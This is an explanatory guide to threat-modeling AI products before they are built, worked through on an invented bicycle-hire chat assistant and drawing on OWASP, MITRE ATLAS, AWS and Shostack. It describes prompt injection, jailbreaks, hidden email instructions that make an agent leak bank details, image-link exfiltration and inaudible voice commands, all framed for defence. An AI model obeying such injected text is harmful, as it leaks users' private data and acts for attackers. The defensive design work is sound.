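# Threat matrices for AI products before building: which threats apply and how bad the worst case is

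## What a threat matrix is and why it is filled in before building

A threat matrix for an AI product is a short table of what an attacker could do through the product, which a team fills in before building it. In each row, the team records one threat, whether it applies to the planned design and why, how bad the result would be if a capable attacker succeeded, and how the team will respond. This is part of threat modeling, the security engineering practice of looking for what could go wrong in a system before it does.

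The matrix below is for an invented product, a chat assistant that a bicycle-hire company plans for its website. Signed-in customers type questions, and the assistant answers in plain text from help articles that staff write. It can look up a booking by its number, which returns a phone number, the hire dates and a pick-up station. It can also move a booking to another day. The company rents its language model from a supplier on a prepaid account of $500 a month. It holds records of 40,000 past customers and has about 60 future bookings at any time.

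| Threat | Applies? | Reason | Route | Worst-case impact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Applies | The lookup accepts any booking number, and the reply goes to whoever typed it | Typed message | Critical: phone numbers and movements of 40,000 people | Limit the lookup to the signed-in customer's own bookings |
| Tool abuse | Applies | The assistant can move any booking | Typed message | Medium: 60 bookings moved, which staff restore from a log | Put the same limit on moving bookings |
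| Harmful or false output | Applies | The model writes free text | Typed message | Medium: screenshots of abuse or of an invented price | Let the website, not the model, display prices |
| Manipulated decision | Does not apply | The assistant approves, ranks and scores nothing | None | Not graded | Look again if the company adds refunds |
| Poisoned stored data | Does not apply | Only staff edit the articles, booking fields hold no free text, and there is no memory | None | Not graded | Look again if the company adds memory |
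| Resource exhaustion | Applies | Every message costs money | Flood of messages | Medium: $500 and a chat that stays down until staff top up the account | Cap messages per customer |
| Theft of the model or prompt | Applies | A customer can coax out the assistant's standing instructions | Typed message | Low: they hold only a tone of voice and opening hours | Accept |

The grades run from low, a nuisance that staff can undo at once, to critical, irreversible or large-scale harm. The layout draws on published guidance, but the choice of columns and rows is a convention, and a team whose product needs an eighth row should add one.

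### The parts of an AI product and the attacks on them

Security reviews become difficult when reviewers treat "the AI" as one component, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, and the overview opens its AI Exchange, a guide of more than 300 pages. For the purposes of a matrix, six parts matter:

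- The model takes in text, and sometimes images or sound, and produces an answer. In most new products it is a large language model (LLM).
- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that developers place ahead of every user's message.
- Retrieval looks up documents and inserts passages from them into the model's input. It lets a company chatbot answer from company files on which nobody trained the model. Engineers also call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
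- Tools are functions the model can call to read from or act on another system, such as sending email or running code.
- Memory is whatever the product keeps from earlier steps or conversations and feeds back to the model.
- The output display shows the answer to a person. It can also leak. An attacker may get the model to write an image link whose address contains private data, and the reader's browser then delivers that data to the attacker's server as it fetches the image.

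The bicycle assistant has all of these except memory.

Text from all these sources reaches the model in a single stream. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives this as one of the main reasons AI changes threat modeling, because an AI system may treat hostile text as a command, whereas ordinary software treats untrusted input as data. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in this way.

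Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions, and indirect when they arrive in a document, web page or message that the product reads. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a direct example, in which someone tells a translation app to ignore its directions and print a taunt instead. In *PHANTOM-B*, the security consultant Adam Shostack (2026) gives a harmless indirect example from his own company's website, a comment asking any LLM that summarizes the page to praise his training courses. He also describes multi-stage injection, which gets past many filters by spreading the attack over several messages.

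A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to drop its safety limits, such as a request for a napalm recipe that claims the user's grandmother used to teach it. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) gives "jailbreaking" as the colloquial name for direct prompt injection, while IBM treats the two as different techniques. Although one message can do both, it is useful to separate them in a matrix because a jailbreak affects what the model will produce, while an injection affects whose instructions the product carries out.

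An attack can result in data exfiltration or tool abuse. Data exfiltration means getting non-public data out of the product to someone with no right to it. Tool abuse means making the product use one of its tools for the attacker's purposes.

### Four questions, asked early

Much threat modeling today follows the four questions explained in Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). A team answers the first, "What are we working on?", by describing the product before it draws the table. The answers to "What can go wrong?" fill most of the matrix: the threat, the reason it applies, the route and the worst-case impact. The decision column records the answer to "What are we going to do about it?", and Shostack's four options are to mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", has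 no column. A team can only answer it by checking the finished table and, later, the finished product.

Shostack argues for asking early by analogy with construction. Builders who pour concrete in the wrong place have to break it out or replan the rest of the building. The same problem is less visible in software, where a change to an interface, a file format or a log message affects every other program that relies on it. A team that discovers a risk late has fewer choices and tends to argue about priorities. He gives no cost figures, so this is a practitioner's argument rather than a measurement, but the bicycle company shows how it would work. Today the limit on the booking lookup is one line in a specification. A year after launch, the call center's screens may depend on the lookup accepting any number, and adding the limit would then be a project for two teams.

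The reason to fill in the matrix before building is stronger for AI products, because a team may not be able to fix a flaw it finds later. Engineers can usually close a hole they find late in ordinary software, but Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. When OWASP (2026) announced the newest edition of its list of LLM risks, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, similarly advised teams to assume the AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. If this is right, the size of the loss depends mostly on which data, tools and outputs the model can reach, and a team chooses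 those at the design stage.

Leaving something out is then the easiest control. In one of Shostack's examples, a company considers collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up, but drops the idea when it sees that it would have to protect pictures it would never use again. OWASP applies the same reasoning to the model itself, since removing an unnecessary AI component removes every AI-related risk along with it. When people want a feature that cannot be defended without unacceptable harm, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature rather than accepting the risk by default. The bicycle company's assistant has no use for the phone number that the lookup returns, so the lookup doesn't need to return it.

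The drawback of working this early is that the design documents are all a team has. Microsoft also holds that threat modeling works only when teams base it on how the system actually operates, not on the simplified version in design documents. Before building, every row is a claim about a plan, and a developer who later turns on clickable links in the chat window can make a row false without opening the table. The matrix has a reason column mainly so that later readers can check each row. They can confirm "there is no memory" in a minute, but "does not apply" on its own gives them nothing to check.

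Shostack avoids the question "What are we building?" because it can lead a team to analyze the whole system, including the finished parts, and so to reopen old decisions endlessly. The wording matters mainly when a company is adding an AI feature to software it already runs, rather than building a new product. In that case, the matrix should cover only the feature and whatever the feature can reach.

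### Seven outcomes, with the route in its own column

The same seven rows serve for every product:

- Data exfiltration: non-public data reaches someone with no right to it.
- Tool abuse: the product acts on another system for the attacker's ends.
- Harmful or false output: people see dangerous, abusive or untrue content that the attacker caused.
- Manipulated decision: the attacker bends a judgment that the product makes, such as an approval, a ranking or a fraud score.
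- Poisoned stored data: the attacker plants or alters content in documents, indexes or memory that the product will rely on later.
- Resource exhaustion: the attacker runs up costs or makes the product unavailable.
- Theft of the model or prompt: the attacker copies the model or extracts the instructions behind it.

The matrix deliberately has no row for prompt injection, because each row names an outcome an attacker would want, and prompt injection is a way of reaching one. Shostack compares it to "popping calc", the custom among security researchers of proving that they have broken into a Windows computer by making it open the calculator. Opening the calculator is harmless, but it shows that something much worse is possible. How much worse depends on the product. Shostack imagines an expense claim for a hotel bill that includes a story about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve her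 employees' out-of-policy spending than to argue. He expects that an LLM processing expenses with no other controls would approve the bill. In a matrix for that product, the outcome is a manipulated decision and the route is direct prompt injection. Typing the same story into the bicycle assistant would gain an attacker nothing, because the assistant doesn't approve anything.

Suppose the bicycle company gave prompt injection its own row anyway. The worst an injected message could do is extract 40,000 phone numbers, so the team would grade the row critical. Data exfiltration is already graded critical because of the same numbers, so a manager reading the table would count one possible disaster twice. The team might also buy a filter for injected messages and mark the row as settled, even though anyone could still get another customer's phone number without injection, by typing that customer's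 booking number into the chat.

OWASP's AI Exchange makes a similar separation. Its guidance on agents (AI systems that act without a person approving each action) recommends treating "goal hijacking" as an impact and looking for the attack vectors in prompt injection and related paths. The Exchange's summary table also separates the asset and impact from the attack surface and threat, but it lists direct and indirect prompt injection as threats. Moving them to a route column separates routes from threats as well.

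This arrangement spreads a shared weakness over several rows, so a reader has to look down the route column to notice that "typed message" occurs four times in the bicycle table. Some threats also overlap. An attack that makes an assistant email a customer list to an outside address is both tool abuse and data exfiltration. It belongs under data exfiltration, with the email tool noted as part of the route. Poisoned stored data is the hardest of the seven threats to separate from the others, because a planted document often does its damage later, through a threat listed in another row. It still has its own row because the corruption outlasts the attack. To avoid double counting, its grade should reflect only that lasting damage, meaning records that staff can no longer trust and have to clean.

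### What the published catalogues contain

A team can draw its threats from an existing catalogue. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which hundreds of contributors revised in August 2026 using data on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries in order. Some entries are outcomes, some are routes and others are design faults, so they belong in different parts of the matrix. The right-hand column sorts them provisionally.

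| OWASP entry, 2026 | Place in the matrix |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Route, for most rows |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Data exfiltration |
| 3. Excessive agency | Reason, usually under tool abuse: the design grants more than the task needs |
| 4. Supply chain risks | Route, through a supplier |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Poisoned stored data, or a route if the poisoning happens at a supplier |
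| 6. Unbounded consumption | Resource exhaustion, and theft of the model where attackers clone it through mass queries |
| 7. Misinformation | Harmful or false output, if an attacker caused it |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Theft of the prompt, or data exfiltration if the context holds private data |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Reason: a flaw in the retrieval index |
| 10. Improper output handling | Reason: another program or a web page trusts what the model wrote |

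In December 2025, OWASP published a companion list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). OWASP highlighted agent behavior hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists memory and context poisoning, unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents, among other entries. Teams whose products have tools or memory can use the list to add detail to the tool abuse and poisoned stored data rows.

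MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is much larger and maps how attackers operate in general. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, sorts attackers' behavior into 16 tactics, each a goal such as reconnaissance, persistence or exfiltration. It also describes the techniques that serve each tactic and labels them by maturity and by the type of AI concerned. Many tactics are steps toward a harm, so ATLAS is most useful for filling in routes. One phase of work with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and MITRE has switched to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). MITRE calls its chart a matrix too, but it has no column for any particular product.

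Shostack's PHANTOM-B is the shortest of the four catalogues. The name is an acronym for eight things that can go wrong with the LLM parts of a system: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and biases. He means them as prompts for discussion, not categories, so prompt injection can come first without double counting. Several of the eight need no attacker. The seven rows assume an attacker, so a team that fills in only those rows will miss ordinary mistakes unless it looks for them separately.

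Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, reports from client work that engineers find the bigger catalogues take a lot of effort to learn, repeat standard security practice and are full of findings they can't act on. Dandy has an interest in making this complaint, as an employee of Shostack's firm, which promotes PHANTOM-B as the remedy, but it is plausible. Even a shorter catalogue would still describe attacks on AI products in general, and its ranking wouldn't show which threats matter most for a particular design. Prompt injection heads OWASP's 2026 list although, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be true of the industry, but the bicycle company can't infer anything from it about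 its own booking lookup.

Pankajakshan and colleagues made a related criticism in 2024, that the OWASP and MITRE lists did not identify how severe each risk was for the different people involved. They also proposed a "threat matrix", which rated likelihood and impact for three groups: developers who fine-tune models, developers who build on a supplier's model, and end users. These ratings are more specific, but two companies in the same group can still plan very different products. For example, according to OWASP, a team whose training data is not sensitive need not defend against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs that data. The Exchange also says that many projects have protections in place against threats that do not matter to them. To help teams work out which threats in the catalogue apply to a particular system, it provides a decision tree of questions about who trains the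 model, what data enters its input and whether it can trigger actions. A team needs a description of the planned product to answer these questions.

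## Describing the product: data, inputs, tools and outputs

A product profile is a one-page description of a planned product, giving the facts that its threat matrix depends on. The seven questions below are a convention, condensed from two longer published lists. In AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, asks builders to record data flows, assumptions, the types of data involved, and the main design decisions with their reasons. OWASP recommends drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing the parts at each step, and naming an owner or supplier for each part. For the invented bicycle-hire assistant, the profile would look like this:

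| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What non-public data can the model reach, and whose is it? | Phone numbers, hire dates and pick-up stations of 40,000 past customers, and the same for about 60 future bookings |
| Who can put text in front of it? | Signed-in customers, by typing; staff, by editing help articles |
| What can each tool do, and with whose rights? | One reads any booking and one moves any booking, both through the website's own account |
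| Where does output go, and how does it appear? | To the customer who asked, as plain text |
| What does it remember? | Nothing |
| Who trains the model, and who hosts it? | The supplier does both |
| What is undecided? | How long the supplier keeps messages (project manager to check the contract); whether support staff will read past chats, and in what software (head of support to decide) |

### Collecting the facts from a plan

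Before a product exists, the facts about it are spread across the specification, screen sketches, the model supplier's terms, and the list of accounts and permissions that developers expect to need. The team can collect these facts most simply by following one request through the plan, from the customer's input to the displayed answer. At each step, the team asks what data the model could access, who wrote the text it receives, and what the product could change. The team then does the same for anything that runs without a user, such as a nightly job that summarizes new email.

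Each answer should describe what the design permits, such as "The lookup accepts any booking number." "Customers look up their own bookings" only predicts what customers will do, and a team that relied on it would miss the worst threat in the bicycle matrix. AWS asks for assumptions about how people will use the product, and these are worth keeping if the team labels them as assumptions.

The data entry should cover everything the product's accounts can read, even if most questions need very little of it. According to AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, foundation models (large general-purpose models) have no concept of access control over the data they contain or receive. Once a booking is in the model's input, the model has no way to restrict it to the right customer. The entry should also include data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own examples.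 AWS advises classifying a fine-tuned model at the level of the most sensitive data in its training set. It adds that the only fully effective way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from that set and train a new version.

For inputs, the team should name who can write the text and which channel it arrives through. "Documents" could mean manuals that two colleagues edit, or invoices that any stranger can email to the company. Instructions can also arrive as sound. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on systems built around LLMs, describes attacks on voice assistants in which the attacker adds noise to a recording. People don't notice the noise, but the speech recognition software turns it into commands.

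A useful entry for a tool states what the tool does, what limits apply and which account it uses, as in "moves any booking, through the website's account". The account matters because a product with wider rights than its user can become a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. OWASP warns of this for agents that have their own permissions. The bicycle assistant has the same weakness because customers who can't open the company's booking records themselves can ask the assistant to read from them.

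Output may go to another program as well as to a person. One product that Moia and colleagues analyze solves mathematical problems by having a model write code, which the application then runs, so the product's profile should include the software that runs the code as a destination for output. If people read the output, the profile should specify whether the display loads images and makes links clickable. The memory entry should identify whose later sessions a stored note can reach, because a false note that reaches every user can do far more damage than one that reaches only its author.

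The question about training and hosting settles which problems the team can fix itself. OWASP describes three delivery models:

- With a hosted model, the supplier runs the model, but the customer still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and output handling.
- A company that runs someone else's model on its own servers must also check that the model file is genuine, isolate it and keep its software up to date.
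- A company that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data, the training process and the decision to release.

Many products combine all three. A product might use a hosted language model, a small self-hosted classifier and a fine-tuned model for searching documents. OWASP therefore advises recording responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label.

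For each undecided fact, the team should name the person who will decide it. Until that person decides, the team should fill in the matrix as if the riskier answer were true. For example, the bicycle company has not chosen the software support staff might use to read past chats. If that software displayed images, an image link in a chat could leak data, even though the customer's window shows only plain text.

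### A notation for scenarios

Moia and colleagues propose a much more compact description, a single string that encodes a life-cycle stage, a use case and seven design choices. They call each distinct combination a scenario.

| Field | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ST | Life-cycle stage | D development, O operation |
| UC | Use case | In development: FM foundation model, FT fine-tuning, RG retrieval. In operation: CB chatbot, AP integrated application, AG agent |
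| DP | Source of the training data | U public, R private, H hybrid |
| DI | Where the system is developed or runs | P company premises, C cloud, D user's device, H hybrid |
| SL | Software libraries | P proprietary, O open source, H hybrid |
| SI | Whether users share the model | Y yes, N no |
| IO | How prompts arrive | T text field, A application, V voice, H hybrid |
| AR | What the model can access | N nothing, T tools, D databases, S sensors, I internet, H hybrid |
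| CL | Learning during use | N none, U user feedback, F federated learning |

In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send in only the resulting changes to the model. The retrieval use case covers only building a document collection and a way to search it. A running chatbot that consults the collection counts as a chatbot with database access.

The three operation use cases have stricter definitions than in everyday usage. A chatbot may consult a database, but it has no tools, sensors or internet access. An integrated application stands between the user and the model and writes the prompts, as when a shopping site summarizes customer reviews. An agent decides which actions to take and may have access to anything in the table.

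Suppose the bicycle company's website runs on rented servers and mixes open-source code with its own. The assistant's string would then be:

`ST:O/UC:AG/DP/DI:C/SL:H/SI:Y/IO:T/AR:H/CL:N`

This describes an agent in operation, running in the cloud on mixed software. Many users share its model. It takes typed prompts, has access to more than one kind of resource, and doesn't learn from use. DP, the source of training data, has no value because the paper's map of permitted values treats it as not applicable to running systems, although the paper's own examples fill it in. "Agent" is the closest fit because the product's two tools rule out "chatbot", which is probably what the company would call it, and its text field rules out "integrated application".

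The string records where a system runs and what software it consists of, but it leaves out much of the profile. AR:H shows that the assistant can reach several kinds of resource, but not that one of them holds customers' phone numbers. IO:T shows that prompts arrive through a text field, but not whether the people typing are employees or the general public. No field records where output goes, how it appears, whose rights the tools use, or whether the product has a memory.

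### From scenarios to threats

Moia and colleagues reviewed 198 publications to find out which threats affect which systems, and listed 52 threats. For each threat, they recorded the use cases it affects, its target, the attacker's likely strategy and a severity score. Six threats are in a table for development and 46 are in a table for operation. Of the threats in the operation table, 28 affect chatbots, integrated applications and agents, 14 affect only chatbots, three affect applications and agents, and one, an infection that spreads between agents, affects only agents.

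Knowing the use case therefore rules out fairly few threats, and it may rule out some wrongly. One of the 14 chatbot-only threats is model replication, the cloning of a model through mass queries. The paper's definitions allow agents to have a text field, so an attacker could try this on an agent too. A team that looked up "agent" for the bicycle assistant would drop the threat, even though any customer can type queries into the chat. The threat depends on whether the design lets outsiders query the model repeatedly.

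The paper also points out that reverse engineering affects only models on users' own devices, where an attacker has the model file to take apart. The threat table lists it under all three operation use cases because each can run on a device, so this threat too depends on a design choice, namely whether to run the model there.

The paper analyzes four scenarios using STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving proof of who did it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

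1. A company trains its own model on its premises, using data from the public internet. The six risks listed mostly concern the training process, including poisoned data, tampered software from suppliers and dishonest insiders.
2. A chatbot runs entirely on a user's device, with an off-the-shelf model and no access to other resources. The paper lists nine risks. An attacker generally needs physical access to the device or has to get malware onto it, but can then study the model at leisure.
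3. The mathematics application runs in the cloud, searches the internet and learns from user feedback. It has 14 risks. An attacker could submit a problem that leads the model to write malicious code, plant instructions on a web page that the model will read, or submit false feedback.
4. An agent assists a user through a phone and a cloud server, with voice commands, sensors and federated learning. Its risks include a malicious email whose hidden instruction the agent carries out, inaudible voice commands and false contributions to the shared learning.

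We can't tell from the second and third scenarios whether moving from a device to the cloud is what adds five risks, because the two differ in every field of the string except the life-cycle stage. The third and fourth are easier to compare, because only the use case, the input origin and the kind of learning differ. The change in learning replaces poisoned feedback with poisoned federated updates, and voice input adds the attack on speech recognition.

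The third and fourth scenarios also have the same value for access, AR:H, and in both an attacker may be able to run code. In the mathematics application, the example attack starts with a problem that the attacker submits. The agent reads the user's email, so anyone who knows the address can attempt the attack without using the product. A team planning either product would need to know how an attacker could reach it, but the string doesn't show this difference.

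### Sorting by ownership, autonomy or use case

AWS's scoping matrices sort products into a few numbered classes. The generative AI matrix has five, ordered by how much of the model and its data a company owns: consumer apps, enterprise apps, pre-trained models, fine-tuned models and self-trained models (AWS, 2024). An employee who brainstorms on a public chat site is in Scope 1, and a company that trains a video model from scratch is in Scope 5. AWS's example for Scope 3 is a customer support chatbot that combines a supplier's model with the company's own data, which fits the bicycle assistant well. A company can use the scope to work out whose contracts to read and which parts it must secure itself. The scope doesn't depend on how private the data is, so a chatbot that could reach nothing more private than opening hours would also be in Scope 3.

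For agents, AWS published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* in November 2025. It distinguishes agency, meaning what a system is permitted and able to do, from autonomy, meaning how freely it acts without a person. AWS explains the four scopes with a single example, an assistant that arranges meetings:

- Scope 1, no agency: the assistant reads calendars and suggests a time, and the user books the meeting.
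- Scope 2, prescribed agency: it offers to send the invitation and waits for approval.
- Scope 3, supervised agency: once asked, it books the best time without checking back.
- Scope 4, full agency: it notices in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session without anyone asking.

The scopes are a clear way to think about supervision, and AWS uses them to decide how strict an agent's controls should be. They are a less reliable guide to which threats apply. If the bicycle assistant could only look up bookings, it would be in Scope 1, the read-only class, and would still expose every customer's phone number. Adding a confirmation button for moving a booking would take the present design from Scope 3 to Scope 2. But whoever typed the booking number would also press the button, so an attacker would approve their own request. A profile should therefore record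 who gives approval as well as whether the product requires it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts AI systems by use case. It is preparing overlays, which are sets of security controls selected from its catalogue and adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents, and controls for AI developers. NIST adopted this title in October 2026, when it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS. The change followed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes.

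The overlays are not yet ready to use. NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for predictive AI in January and planned to release the first full drafts by the end of June and the final versions of all volumes in 2027. The project page, which NIST updated on October 20, lists nothing newer than the January outline.

The outline is still informative, because NIST had to divide predictive AI further. One of its examples predicts equipment failures from a company's own sensor data. The other screens job applicants' resumes, so outsiders write its input. Either model may run on the company's premises or with a third party. NIST thus separates products of the same type by who supplies the data and who hosts the model, which are two of the questions in a profile.

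### Type or attributes

Sorting products by type is quick. Anyone who has seen a demonstration can say "it's a chatbot", and a company with hundreds of AI features may have no other practical way to decide which to examine first. But whether a threat applies depends on the product's attributes, and knowing the type only lets you guess at those. Two invented products that their owners both call chatbots show how much the attributes can differ.

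| | Museum chatbot | Property manager's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Non-public data | None | Tenants' files and bank details |
| Who can put text in front of it | Visitors, by typing | Staff, by typing; anyone who emails the office |
| Tools | None | Sends email and changes rent records, through the office's account |
| Output | Plain text, to the visitor who asked | Text with images and links, to staff; email, to anyone |
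| Memory | None | Notes on each tenant |
| Training and hosting | A supplier does both | The company fine-tunes the model and runs it on its own servers |

The answers differ in every row. A stranger could send the property manager's office an email with hidden instructions to forward a tenant's bank details. The museum's chatbot has no bank details and can't read or send email. A single threat list for "chatbots" would either include threats the museum doesn't face or omit some that the property manager does.

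More careful types than "chatbot" would separate these two products, but they would still miss important differences in what a product can access. Moia and colleagues would class the museum's product as a chatbot and the property manager's as an agent, and AWS would put them in different scopes because only one uses a fine-tuned model. Suppose the bicycle company puts the planned limit on its booking lookup. The profile changes from "reads any booking" to "reads the customer's own bookings", and customers can no longer get other people's phone numbers. The assistant's string, AWS scopes and delivery model stay the same. None of the published schemes has a place to record this change, though it affects the matrix more than anything they do record.

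OWASP similarly suggests asking about an agent's specific properties, such as whether the model can trigger actions, whether untrusted data comes in, and whether actions can send data out. It advises against treating "agentic" as a single category, since the word covers everything from a camera that opens a door to a group of agents that plan and act without human intervention.

A profile includes only the facts a team thinks to ask about. The planners of a voice assistant might list everyone who can type to it and forget that commands can also come from a nearby loudspeaker. A published type can remind them of such threats. Moia and colleagues' agent scenario, for example, includes the attack on speech recognition. The team should therefore spend a few minutes finding the closest published type and reading its list of threats before writing the profile. Where the two differ about the planned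 product, the team should go by the profile.

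## Deciding which threats apply

Once the profile is written, a team can go through the seven rows of the matrix and decide whether each threat applies. The answer depends on the threat's preconditions, which are the facts about the design that must be true for the threat to occur. For example, tool abuse cannot occur in a product that has no tools, however skilled the attacker is.

### The AI Exchange decision tree

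OWASP's AI Exchange provides a decision tree with two steps, named after columns in its one-page summary. The "When" step is for deciding whether a threat applies in theory, and the "Impact" step is for deciding whether the harm would be bad enough to need treatment. Suppose a user tries to get a chatbot to insult them. The threat applies in theory, because the user can type to the model and the model can write insults. For impact, OWASP suggests asking whether it is really a problem if someone who wants to be offended succeeds. A game studio might accept that outcome, but a children's hospital probably wouldn't.

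The table lists the main questions, the rows they affect and the answers for the invented bicycle-hire assistant.

| OWASP's question | Threats to consider | Place in the matrix | Bicycle assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Direct prompt injection, if an attacker can supply input and the output could do harm; indirect prompt injection, if untrusted data enters the prompt | Route, for most rows | Yes, and customers type to it |
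| Who trains or fine-tunes it? | If a supplier does: a model that arrives already poisoned. If the team does: poisoned training data, tampering during development, theft of the model | Route through a supplier; poisoned stored data; theft of the model | The supplier |
| Does the system insert data into the input? | Manipulation or leaking of that data | Poisoned stored data; data exfiltration; theft of the prompt | Yes: help articles, booking details and a system prompt |
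| Who runs the model? | Tampering with the running model, which whoever runs it has to prevent | Route, for most rows | The supplier |
| Does it classify things? | Evasion: input data that misleads the model into a wrong decision | Manipulated decision | No |
| Can it trigger actions? | Worse results from the threats above; theft of data, if an action can send it out | Tool abuse; data exfiltration | Yes: it can move bookings |
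| Is the training, inserted or input data sensitive? | Leaks through the output, from storage or at the supplier | Data exfiltration | Yes: phone numbers and hire dates |

OWASP adds that a product's text output can attack the software that displays it, for example when a web page runs a script that the model wrote. OWASP doesn't include a question about resource exhaustion because it advises every team to protect against that.

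Two of the questions need adjusting before they can show whether a threat applies. OWASP counts the system prompt as data inserted into the model's input, so the answer to that question is yes for almost every product. OWASP's separate list for retrieval systems has a more useful question, which is whether anyone other than trusted engineers can add, edit or influence the documents. The bicycle company trusts the staff who edit its help articles, and customers can't change the articles, so an attacker has no obvious way to poison them.

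To decide whether the manipulated decision row applies, the team should ask whether the product approves, ranks or scores anything. Asking only whether it classifies things is too narrow. A spammer who adds certain words to an email to get it past a filter is evading a classifier. An LLM that approves expense claims may not be a classifier in the usual sense, but an attacker can still change its decisions by injecting an instruction.

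OWASP raises model theft only for teams that train or fine-tune a model, and only if the model is intellectual property or an attacker could evade it. The second condition is easy to overlook. A small company's fraud detector may be worth nothing to competitors, but a fraudster with a copy could test false claims on it until one got through, without the company noticing.

The matrix separates OWASP's two steps more strictly, because the "Applies?" column records only whether the threat can occur. For example, OWASP advises protecting a system prompt if it is sensitive. The bicycle assistant's prompt contains only a tone of voice and opening hours, so the company could drop the threat at the "Impact" step. In the matrix, the threat still applies, with a low grade and a decision to accept it. If a developer later puts a password in the prompt, someone can regrade the existing row.

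### A test for each row

OWASP's tree leads from facts to threats, but a team filling in a matrix needs to work from each threat back to the facts that would make it possible. The tests below are a working convention built from OWASP's questions. Data exfiltration and theft have several lines because an attacker can carry them out in different ways.

| Threat | Applies if all of these are true |
|---|---|
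| Data exfiltration by manipulation | An attacker can influence the model; the model can reach non-public data; an outbound channel leads to the attacker |
| Data exfiltration at a supplier | Prompts or answers contain non-public data; an outside company handles them in readable form |
| Data exfiltration from training data | The data, or the fact that someone is in it, is non-public; an attacker can query the model or get hold of its file |
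| Data exfiltration from stored copies | The product keeps non-public data in an index, a memory or logs; someone with no right to the data could get into them |
| Tool abuse | The product has a tool; an attacker can influence the model |
| Harmful or false output | People see what the model produces; an attacker can influence it |
| Manipulated decision | The product approves, ranks or scores something, or another program does so from its output; an attacker can influence what it judges |
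| Poisoned stored data | The product relies on stored content; an attacker can add to it or change it, directly or through someone else |
| Resource exhaustion | An attacker can make the product do work; the work costs money or uses limited capacity |
| Theft of the prompt | There is a system prompt; an attacker can query the model and see its answers |
| Theft of the model | An attacker can query the model many times, or get hold of its file |

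A row applies if every condition on at least one of its lines is true. The team can therefore write "does not apply" only if it finds a false condition on every line. Data exfiltration is hard to rule out because it has four lines, and teams that think only of prompt injection will check only one of them.

The same logic applies when answers are missing. One false condition rules out a line, even if the others are unknown. If no condition is false but one is unknown, the team assumes the riskier answer and keeps the line open. For example, the bicycle company hasn't chosen its software for reading past chats. An attacker can influence the model and the model can reach private data, so a leak through that software remains possible until the head of support chooses a product that doesn't load images.

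The precondition "Can influence the model" is true as soon as text, images or sound from an untrusted person can reach the model. A precondition is false only if something outside the model makes it false. A filter for injected instructions or a rule in the system prompt doesn't make this one false, since an attacker may get past the filter or get the model to ignore the rule.

An attacker's motive isn't a precondition either. OWASP recommends asking what someone could gain by misleading a model, and gives the example of a patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis. The patient has no interest in a wrong answer and little control over the picture. But OWASP also gives an exception, a patient who paints their skin to claim compensation from a restaurant whose food they say caused a disease. A team that had removed the row for lack of motive would have missed this case. Motive affects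 how likely an attack is, and it can change without any change to the design.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The test for exfiltration by manipulation comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who named its three conditions the "lethal trifecta" in 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Each condition is common and often harmless on its own, but a product that has all three can pass private data to someone who has no account on it.

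OWASP describes the first step more exactly, saying that the attacker's text has to reach the model during the session of a user who has the access the attacker wants. In the property manager's office, for example, a stranger's email with hidden instructions does nothing until a member of staff asks the assistant to deal with the day's messages. The assistant then reads the instructions while working with the office's access rights, so it can look up a tenant's bank details and send them to the stranger.

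The conditions are easier to meet when the attacker is also the user. If a customer types someone else's booking number into the bicycle assistant, that message influences the model, and the reply is the outbound channel. The outbound condition is true even if the assistant only answers the person who asked, because that person is the attacker.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is similar, but it limits what a design may combine. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

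- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need some other reliable way to check them.

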